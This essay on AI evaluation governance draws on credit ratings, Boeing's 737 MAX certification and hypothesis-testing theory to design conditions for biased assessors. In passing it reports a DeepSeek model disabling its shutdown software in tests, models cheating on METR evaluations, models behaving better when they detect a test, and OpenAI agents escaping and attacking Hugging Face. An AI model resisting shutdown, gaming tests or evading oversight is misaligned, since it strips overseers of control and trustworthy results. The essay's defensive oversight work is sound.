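*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Before S&P began charging issuers, as Moody's already did, Moody's rated the same bonds higher than S&P. Afterwards, S&P's ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, enough to save an issuer about $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating.

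That last result makes it harder to attribute the higher ratings to a general change in S&P's methods. But S&P didn't adopt the new business model at random, and the higher ratings weren't necessarily wrong, since S&P might have been too harsh when investors were paying.

*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examined the same switches and reached a much more favourable conclusion. After an agency began charging issuers, its ratings became relatively more accurate and timely predictors of default. The paper argues that a contract between the agency and the issuer should improve the flow of non-public information. The two findings are compatible, because an agency could have become more generous to its best clients and better informed about most of them.

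Other research makes it harder to attribute the whole effect to better information. Duflo and colleagues cite Griffin and Tang's study of how one agency rated collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of loans and bonds. The agency's surveillance team made more accurate judgements than its more business-oriented ratings team, and the difference between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. Both teams worked for the same agency, so a lack of access to issuers is a less likely explanation, though the teams may have differed in other ways.

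Changing who pays can also reverse the bias. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports preliminary evidence that raters paid by investors favour ratings that suit their clients' positions. This bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could scrutinise the ratings. An AI assessor whose funders worry about catastrophe might similarly be biased towards finding danger, and a well-informed audience might limit this too.

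### Boeing employees as the regulator's representatives

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new aircraft before airlines can fly it, but it can let the manufacturer's own employees do much of the checking. The FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks for Boeing's 737 MAX in 2013. By November 2016, four months before certification, it had delegated 79 of 91. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people on board. In both crashes, a faulty sensor set off flight control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down.

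The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, concludes that delegating FAA certification work to Boeing employees impaired their independence. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of these representatives said they had experienced "undue pressure". The committee also found several cases in which representatives did not pass important safety information to the FAA because no rule required them to. According to Business Jet Traveler, in some instances a representative raised concerns inside the company in 2016 but not with the regulator, and Boeing didn't adequately change the design.

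This is good evidence that people doing a regulator's job on a company's payroll felt pressure and that information stayed inside the company, but weaker evidence that delegation caused the crashes. The survey doesn't show how many representatives gave in, and we can't compare the 737 MAX with the same plane certified entirely by the FAA. The FAA had delegated work for more than 50 years, and American airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018. Good Morning America reported that the FAA's administrator, Stephen Dickson, denied that the system was broken but conceded that it could improve.

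Public officials didn't always resist the pressure either. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that FAA managers had overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour on the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. In a survey of the FAA's safety staff, nearly half of respondents disagreed that the agency based safety decisions on data regardless of outside pressure. But according to the committee, both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the MAX's certification had complied with the regulations. If they were right, a neutral judge applying the same rules might also have approved the aircraft.

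### How far the evidence carries over to AI

AI has only a handful of leading developers and few organisations that can examine their models in depth, whereas Gujarat had hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms. Even if a lottery assigned assessors to developers, an assessor that upset one company might soon need access from it again. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors in concentrated markets have stronger reasons to protect their reputations, because they would lose more from a scandal. But they add that without regulatory oversight, reporting hasn't been reliably honest even in very concentrated American markets.

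Frequent rotation would also be more expensive for AI evaluations than for pollution audits. A pollution auditor needs about a day per visit, while METR's researchers needed eleven weeks at Anthropic. Duflo and colleagues recommend assignments of more than a year where auditors need a long time to learn a client's business. But longer assignments may make embedded evaluators less impartial, because they spend months among the people whose work they judge. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests can't remain impartial, even if they mean to be honest.

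The repeated readings would be the hardest part to copy in AI assessment. The colleges measured the same pollutant at the same outlet with the same equipment, so a large and systematic difference from the original readings pointed to misreporting. An AI assessor can rerun an automated test if the developer has kept the exact version of the model, its tools and its instructions, but can't re-measure whether a safety case is "sufficient". Even one honest team can get very different results from different methods, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol. A lenient assessor could therefore choose the most convenient of several defensible methods without inventing any data.

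Developers also control much of what assessors see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that even the best outside assessments of AI use much less non-public information than independent audits in more established industries do. A technical report by Frontier Model Forum (2025) says developers may choose when to bring in assessors and how deeply they look, based on what is most likely to produce meaningful results. That freedom can make tests more useful, but a developer can also use it to keep an assessor away from a problem it already suspects.

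These differences make the size of the Gujarat effect a poor forecast for AI. But the basic incentive is much the same, because Illinois will let developers choose and pay their auditors, as Gujarat let its plants do. It seems reasonable to expect some leniency from those auditors, though nobody has measured it.

### When independence costs access or expertise

The credit rating evidence supports a serious objection to strict independence, that a biased expert may reach better verdicts than a neutral judge who knows little. The FAA gave work to Boeing's employees partly because they knew the aircraft better than FAA staff did. In AI, a rule barring everyone who had worked for a developer, or hoped to, would exclude many of the people best able to find a model's faults.

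One common measure of a judge's error combines the two problems:

average squared error = b² + s²,

where b is the judge's bias and s is the typical size of its random errors. Suppose attackers can defeat a safeguard 5% of the time. A company insider tends to underestimate this by one percentage point, with random errors of about one point. An outsider has no bias, but random errors of about three points because of poor access. The insider's average squared error is 2, and the outsider's is 9.

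The insider's estimates are much more accurate, but it may still reach the wrong verdict more often. If the condition allows a failure rate of at most 4.5%, this safeguard should fail. Assuming normally distributed errors, the insider would wrongly pass it about 69% of the time and the outsider about 43%. If the true failure rate were 8%, the insider would wrongly pass it less than 1% of the time and the outsider about 12%. Expertise therefore helps more when a safeguard exceeds the limit by a wide margin, while even a small bias can decide close cases.

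Bias may also be strongest where it does the most damage. Jiang and colleagues found that S&P raised its ratings only where the conflict was greatest. A judge could be very accurate across a hundred routine model updates and still be too lenient on the one release that mattered most to the company. That error would barely lower the judge's average accuracy, which is what the rating study with the more favourable result measured.

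The trade-off also depends partly on how the law grants access. The engineering colleges in Gujarat were independent and experienced, and their inspectors could enter the plants. In the EU, the Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access to a model for them, so those experts don't need the developer's goodwill. Expertise takes longer to obtain than access. Desai argues that technical evaluators understand how models behave and professional auditors know how to examine controls and evidence, but neither group is automatically qualified to judge a whole AI system.

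### A study of AI assessors

An experiment could separate the effect of an assessor's stake from the effect of its access. Researchers would randomly place assessments in one of four groups:

| | Limited access | Full access |
|---|---|---|
| The developer chooses and pays the assessor | Group A | Group B |
| A lottery chooses, and a central fund pays | Group C | Group D |

Groups B and D have equally good access, so a difference between them would show the effect of who chooses and pays the assessor. Comparing C with D would show how much access matters when the assessor is independent. Comparing B with C addresses the objection directly, because B has a dependent assessor with good information and C has an independent one without it.

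The researchers would need to know the correct verdict on each model, which is seldom possible with real releases. They could prepare models with hidden faults, such as one that cheats only when it sees a particular phrase, and mix them with sound ones. Assessors would write reports without knowing which were which. If group B missed faults that group D caught, that would be good evidence of leniency. The researchers could use the sound models to check for the opposite bias, since an assessor that gained from finding danger might condemn those too.

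The stakes would have to be real. An assessor that knows it is taking part in an exercise, with no valuable contract to lose, may behave better than usual. Researchers could reduce this problem by running a second study on actual releases, with two assessors who have the same access to each model. The developer would choose and pay one, and a lottery and a central fund would take care of the other. The number of releases needed for an 80% chance of detecting a bias of size δ is about

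7.85 × (σ/δ)²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two assessors' scores. A bias of half a standard deviation would take 32 releases. Five developers that each released a major model every ten weeks would provide that many in about 15 months. A bias of a fifth of a standard deviation would take nearly 200 releases, or almost eight years, so the models with planted faults would have to supply most of the evidence on smaller biases.

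## Writing conditions for judges who are not neutral

The experiments that could measure AI assessors' bias would take years, and developers will release new systems before those experiments are finished. Anyone who writes a condition now has to assume that the judge may be biased, and decide how much discretion to give the judge.

### How much discretion to leave

Deciding how much discretion to give a judge who is not neutral is an example of what economists call the delegation problem, which Bengt Holmström began to study formally in the 1970s. A judge should have less discretion the further their interests are from the public's. But a rigid rule does more harm when the judge knows more that the rule-writer doesn't, because it keeps the judge from using that knowledge.

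| | The judge knows little that the rule-writer doesn't | The judge knows much that the rule-writer doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's interest is close to the public's | A fixed rule and discretion work about equally well | Leave wide discretion |
| The judge's interest is far from the public's | Fix the pass mark | Leave discretion within limits, and check how the judge uses it |

A developer judging its own model belongs in the bottom right corner, since it knows the most and has the most to gain. An official with a grudge against a company and no technical staff belongs in the bottom left.

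Suppose the highest acceptable failure rate for a safeguard depends on the product. The rule-writer knows only that this rate is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 4%. The judge knows the exact rate but always allows a slightly higher one. The table gives the average squared error, in squared percentage points, under three arrangements.

| Arrangement | Judge allows 1 point too much | Judge allows 2 points too much |
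|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit of 2% | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Full discretion | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| Discretion below the best cap | 0.67 (cap of 3%) | 1.33 (cap of 2%) |

With a mildly lenient judge, a cap works better than either a fixed limit or full discretion. Once the judge allows two points too much, the best cap leaves no discretion, because the judge always wants at least 2% and so always chooses the cap. If the acceptable rate could instead lie anywhere from 0 to 8%, a fixed limit of 4% would have an error of 5.33, and even a judge who allows two points too much would do better.

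If a judge is too strict, the rule should instead limit how much the judge may demand. Nobody knows the size of an AI judge's bias, so in practice a rule-writer can't calculate the best cap this way. The rule-writer can still limit the judge in the direction of the likely bias, or in both directions if the bias could go either way.

### When an unsafe product isn't worth testing

The applicant also has an interest in the result, so a developer that knows its product is unsafe may still apply and hope to pass by luck. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information* (Tetenov, 2014) models this as a game. The regulator first announces a pass mark. The developer, which knows whether its product is safe, then decides whether to pay for the test. If it does, the regulator applies the mark to the result.

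Let C be the cost of testing, V the value of approval to the developer, and α the chance that an unsafe product passes. The developer's expected gain from trying with an unsafe product is

αV − C,

so trying gains it nothing when α is at most C/V. If testing costs $5 million and approval is worth $5 billion, that is 0.1%. With the customary 5%, a developer that knew its model was unsafe could expect to gain $245 million by applying.

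The cost of a test relative to the value of passing it differs greatly between industries. Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, puts this ratio at around 15% for an average Phase III drug trial, the large, expensive kind that usually precedes approval. AI tests will often be cheap compared with the value of a release, so they need a much lower false-pass rate. Showing that a safeguard fails at most 0.3% of the time would take about 2,300 trials without a failure at a false-pass rate of 0.1%, compared with 1,000 at 5%.

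A mark laxer than C/V would make it profitable to test some harmful products. A stricter one would reject more good products without deterring any more bad ones. Setting the mark at C/V also doesn't require the regulator to guess how many applicants have bad products. Tetenov shows that a regulator willing to make that guess should be somewhat more lenient, because approving more good products makes up for the bad ones that get through. That may be sensible for drugs that merely don't work, but it is a poor trade when a bad product could help someone with a pathogen.

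#### What the model assumes

The most doubtful assumption for AI is that the developer knows whether its product is safe. Tetenov extends the result to developers who are unsure, but only under conditions that include a limit on how fast the value of approval rises with quality. In his counterexample, a product has a 90% chance of being harmful and a 10% chance of being very good. Approval is worth nothing to the maker if the product is harmful and 10 if it is very good. The test costs 0.5, and the C/V rule sets the false-pass rate for a product with no effect at one half. On average, the maker gains 0.34 by applying and the public loses 0.06. A frontier developer may well be in this position, since its profits would be enormous if the model turned out well and its losses couldn't exceed its assets if it didn't.

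Tetenov also assumes that developers care only about expected profit. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) shows that the share of approved products that are bad depends on applicants' attitudes to risk and private beliefs. A company that fears falling behind might take a bet that loses money on average.

The regulator must know both C and V, and the developer must spend C before seeing the result. Developers would have a reason to understate V, since claiming $500 million instead of $5 billion would raise the permitted false-pass rate to 1%. C shouldn't include money the developer would have spent on testing anyway, because that spending has no deterrent effect.

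Finally, the regulator has to keep to the announced pass mark, because a strict mark achieves little if the judge may waive it. If a lenient judge excuses one failure in a hundred, the true chance of a false pass rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%, and an unsafe application that would otherwise break even has an expected profit of about $50 million.

#### Cheap tests, repeated attempts and penalties

If testing costs only $50,000, the permitted false-pass rate falls to 0.001%. An automated test could still meet this, since the number of clean trials needed for the 0.3% claim rises only to about 3,800. A laboratory trial with novices would fall far short. The rule-writer could raise C by charging a fee. In the extreme case Tetenov describes, where developers are certain about their products, a regulator could ignore the test results and approve any developer that spent as much as approval of a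 useless product would be worth. But a developer that was sincerely wrong about its model would also pay, and so would be approved.

Repeated attempts weaken the deterrent if the developer pays C once and retries for free, as with the company that privately runs a test nine times and submits the tenth result. If ten attempts cost $5 million in total, the deterrent holds only if the false-pass rate for each attempt is no higher than about 0.01%. When every attempt costs C, retrying doesn't weaken the deterrent, because each attempt carries the same expected loss. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025) similarly notes that a good threshold discourages people from fishing for a favourable result only to the extent that collecting data is costly.

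A penalty F for failing has the opposite effect. The expected gain becomes αV − C − (1 − α)F, so the highest false-pass rate that still deters is

(C + F)/(V + F).

A penalty of $50 million would raise it from 0.1% to about 1.1%, while SB 53's maximum of $1 million would raise it only to 0.12%. Developers of safe models that fail by bad luck would pay the penalty too, and some might hide doubtful results.

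#### Matching the reward to the evidence

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates et al., 2022) replaces the yes-or-no decision with a contract. The applicant pays to take part, and the strength of its evidence limits how much it can earn. The regulator sets this limit so that an applicant with a bad product expects to lose money. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) calls such a scheme incentive-compatible because it discourages people who know their product is bad from running a trial.

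For AI, the contract could take the form of a staged release. If the test costs $5 million, a result that an unsafe model would get 10% of the time could justify access worth up to $50 million, such as a release to a few dozen firms, and one it would get 0.1% of the time could justify up to $5 billion. If the same test unlocks several stages, each cap must be lower, since the chances of reaching them add up. The regulator would also have to assume that harm grows with revenue, which is doubtful when one customer could cause a catastrophe.

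Later papers refine the approach. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) uses an applicant's decision to run a trial as evidence in itself, because it reveals something about the applicant's private beliefs. The paper recommends a false-pass rate strictly below C/V. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) extends the framework to adaptive experiments, and its regulator decides how widely a company may market a treatment.

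### Which bias each design choice answers

All these models assume a regulator that wants to approve good products and reject bad ones. If the judge has other interests, the procedure has to compensate for them.

Different people should write the condition, run the tests and reach the verdict. A writer who also decides can set the pass mark with a particular model in mind, and a tester who also decides can pick the method that gives the preferred answer. For example, METR's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol varied enormously depending on how METR counted cheating. Separating the roles reduces bias in either direction, but only if the writers fix the method before anyone has results.

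If a lottery assigns assessors and a central fund pays them, as in the Gujarat experiment, they need not fear losing a developer as a client. Assessors can also work without the developer's help. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* describes how Fangcun AI, a safety group in Beijing, tested a DeepSeek model through its public interface. Fangcun received no funding, computing power or private access from DeepSeek, so the company had no support to withdraw in response to a harsh report. Fangcun found that after a warning, the model disabled its shutdown software in 39% of tests, but in only 2% when told to allow the shutdown. But outsiders who use a public interface can't test a model before its release or inspect a developer's internal systems. A lottery can also still pick assessors who gain from finding danger, so the list it draws from should include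 assessors with different kinds of funders.

A second tester makes leniency risky. Suppose a tester gains g from a lenient report and loses L if someone exposes it. If re-checks cover a share q of reports and detect leniency with probability d, leniency doesn't pay when

q × d × L ≥ g.

If a second tester re-checks one report in five and detects a hidden problem half the time, a tester that hides a problem has a one-in-ten chance of being caught, so it must stand to lose at least ten times what it gains. Losing its licence might be enough. Re-checks also expose a tester that exaggerates danger, provided that the second tester doesn't know the first result and doesn't share the first tester's interests. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's ambassador-at-large and former digital minister, made the general case for "more than one invigilator" in archive.tw's *Has AI gone critical* (2026), after OpenAI's agents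 attacked Hugging Face.

Published reasons make favouritism and grudges easier to detect, because outsiders can compare how a judge treated similar models. A judge can invent plausible reasons for one verdict more easily than consistent reasons for many. *Audit Cards* (2025) lists what readers need to know about an evaluation: who the auditors were, what they covered, their methods and access, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. The AI Evaluator Forum wants companies to let evaluators report where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.

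Deadlines stop an obstructive judge from blocking a model by never ruling on it. But if the model is released automatically when the deadline passes, a lenient judge can approve it without signing anything. The default outcome should therefore depend on whether the harm is reversible. Tang draws the same line in *Platform Originals* (archive.tw, 2026), a conversation from August. For irreversible harms, a missed deadline could send the file to another judge while the model stays unreleased.

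Appeals can add bias if only developers may bring them. Suppose a judge wrongly approves 10 of every 100 dangerous models, and an appeal panel, whose errors are unrelated to the judge's, also approves 10% of the dangerous models it sees. If developers appeal all 90 refusals, 9 more dangerous models get through, for a total of 19. If testers can also appeal approvals, the panel should catch 9 of the judge's 10 mistakes, which brings the total back to 10.

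Changes to the conditions should apply only to later models unless new evidence of danger appears. This stops a lenient judge from lowering the threshold for a model that is about to fail, and an obstructive one from raising it after the developer has done the work. The exception, which resembles the one in the FDA's special protocol assessments, should allow only stricter criteria, and someone other than the person who wants the change should confirm that the evidence is new. If a test turns out to be faulty, as SWE-bench Verified did, reviewers who don't know how the model answered could remove the bad questions before anyone recalculates the score.

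### Proof that the tested system is the released one

A developer could pass every test honestly and then release a different model. Tang points out that ordinary software solves this problem by giving each version a build number and a hash. The hash is a short string computed from the files, and it almost certainly changes if anyone alters them. Two people whose copies have the same hash can be confident that the copies are identical, so a security test of one applies to the other. An AI company, however, can change the model behind a name such as "4.5" overnight without users being able to tell.

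Published safety tests often can't be matched to a model even by name. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 releases by nine Chinese companies. It could match a published safety result to a specific model for only 31 of them, and only nine of those had a result by launch. Fangcun's report does name the DeepSeek model it tested, but its earliest tests may have covered older versions, because testing ran from October 4 to 25 and DeepSeek released the named version on October 17.

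Tang suggests giving people a hash and the means to replay an output. With the same weights and inputs, and with randomness switched off, the model should produce identical text. An inspector could save some answers during the test and later check that the service offered to the public still gives the same ones. Different chips can round the same arithmetic differently, so exact replay also needs matching hardware or software designed to avoid these rounding differences.

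The tested system sometimes differs from the released one for good reason. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* notes that evaluations often use versions without the guardrails of the public model. Evaluators should use such a version to measure dangerous abilities and the public version to test safeguards. A condition should therefore require a hash of each version, covering its filters and standing instructions as well as its weights.

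Google has tested a related technique, which Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) describe in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. Outside evaluators tested a Gemini Flash Lite model in a secure computing environment where they couldn't see its weights and Google couldn't see their questions. This makes it much harder for a developer to train a model on the test. But the environment runs in Google's own cloud, and Isaac and colleagues don't claim to prove that customers get the model the evaluators tested. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) adds that one evaluator, AVERI, graded its own run and reported to Google confidentially, and that nobody published a safety score for the model.

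### A specimen condition

The clause "the model may be released once adequate safeguards are in place" could become the following condition for a model, M, that might help people make biological weapons. The numbers are invented for illustration, and a real rule-writer would need evidence for each.

1. Use covered: The developer may offer M to the public through its app and programming interface, on servers it controls. It may not publish the weights, and internal use needs a separate condition.
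2. Trigger: The condition applies unless a randomised trial shows, with 95% confidence, that M less than doubles novices' success at a fixed set of biological tasks. Without such a trial, it applies automatically.
3. Thing measured: Testers measure how often M gives dangerous help with its safeguards on. An answer is dangerous if it contains any item on a confidential list that biologists completed before testing.
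4. Pass mark: M gives dangerous help in at most 7 of 20,000 independent attempts. In addition, none of three expert teams, with 400 hours each, finds a single method that gets dangerous help on more than half the questions.
5. Evidence accepted: A lottery selects two testers, and a central fund pays them. Each runs half the attempts, using new and secret questions, and regrades a random fifth of the other's. The developer pays the fund $5 million before each application. The testers log every run and record hashes of the weights, filters and standing instructions. They check every week that the public system matches.
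6. Judge of compliance: A lottery selects three people from a public list. None of them may have written the condition, run the tests or have a stake in M's developer or a competitor. They can't approve a model that misses the pass mark. They can refuse one that meets it only by describing a specific route to harm that the tests missed and the evidence that would settle the doubt. They must raise all such doubts within 30 days unless new evidence appears, and must publish their reasons without dangerous details. The developer or either tester may appeal within 14 days to a second panel, and M stays unreleased until the time for appeal has passed and the second panel has decided any appeal.
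7. Default outcome: The judges have 60 days from receiving the complete file. If they reach no verdict, M stays unreleased and the second panel has 30 days to decide. If that panel reaches no verdict either, a model that met the pass mark may go to 50 vetted organisations. Any other model stays unreleased.
8. Amendment rule: A standards body that judges no models may change the condition and must publish its reasons. Changes apply only to later applications. A stricter rule may apply sooner if the body presents new evidence of danger and the second panel agrees that it is new. The developer may install an urgent repair at once, but the testers must repeat the tests within 30 days. Any other change to the hashed files needs a new application.

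A model whose safeguards fail once in 1,000 attempts would have about a 0.08% chance of meeting the first part of the pass mark. With a $5 million fee, knowingly submitting such a model would lose money on average unless approval was worth more than about $6.4 billion. A model whose safeguards fail once in 10,000 attempts would meet that part 99.9% of the time.

### The specimen under a lenient judge and an obstructive one

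Suppose M gives dangerous help 12 times in 20,000 attempts. A lenient judge could call this adequate under the original clause, but the judges can't approve M under the specimen, so someone who wanted it released would have to change the count. If a tester relabelled five of the dangerous answers as harmless, there would be a 67% chance that the random regrading included at least one of them. It would miss all five about a third of the time, which is a good reason to regrade every answer near the limit.

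Lenient judges have more freedom when M meets the mark. Suppose M gives dangerous help only 5 times, but one tester warns that all the attempts were in English. The judges could publish a weak reply to this warning and approve M anyway. The tester could appeal, but might not if they wanted more work in the industry.

Suppose M gives dangerous help twice and the expert teams find no bypass. Under the original clause, an obstructive judge could keep calling the safeguards inadequate for years. Under the specimen, silence from both panels would delay a limited release by 90 days. The judges could instead refuse M by naming a doubt that would take a year of laboratory work to settle. That might be obstruction or good judgement, and the second panel would have to decide which. The 30-day limit on raising doubts also has a drawback, because a conscientious judge may think of a real danger on day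 40 without any new evidence.

Several things would still depend on trust. The biologists' list may omit a dangerous step, and M may behave better when it detects a test. The developer's servers report their own hashes, so a dishonest developer could send inspectors to the approved model and customers to another. Inspectors could guard against this by sometimes replaying saved questions through ordinary accounts. The developer also decides what counts as an urgent repair. A regulator or court would have to be willing to act if the developer released M without approval.

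The lottery is only as fair as the list it draws from. If the industry nominated most of the people on the list, or a government removed its critics from it, every panel could follow the procedure exactly and still be biased in the same direction.
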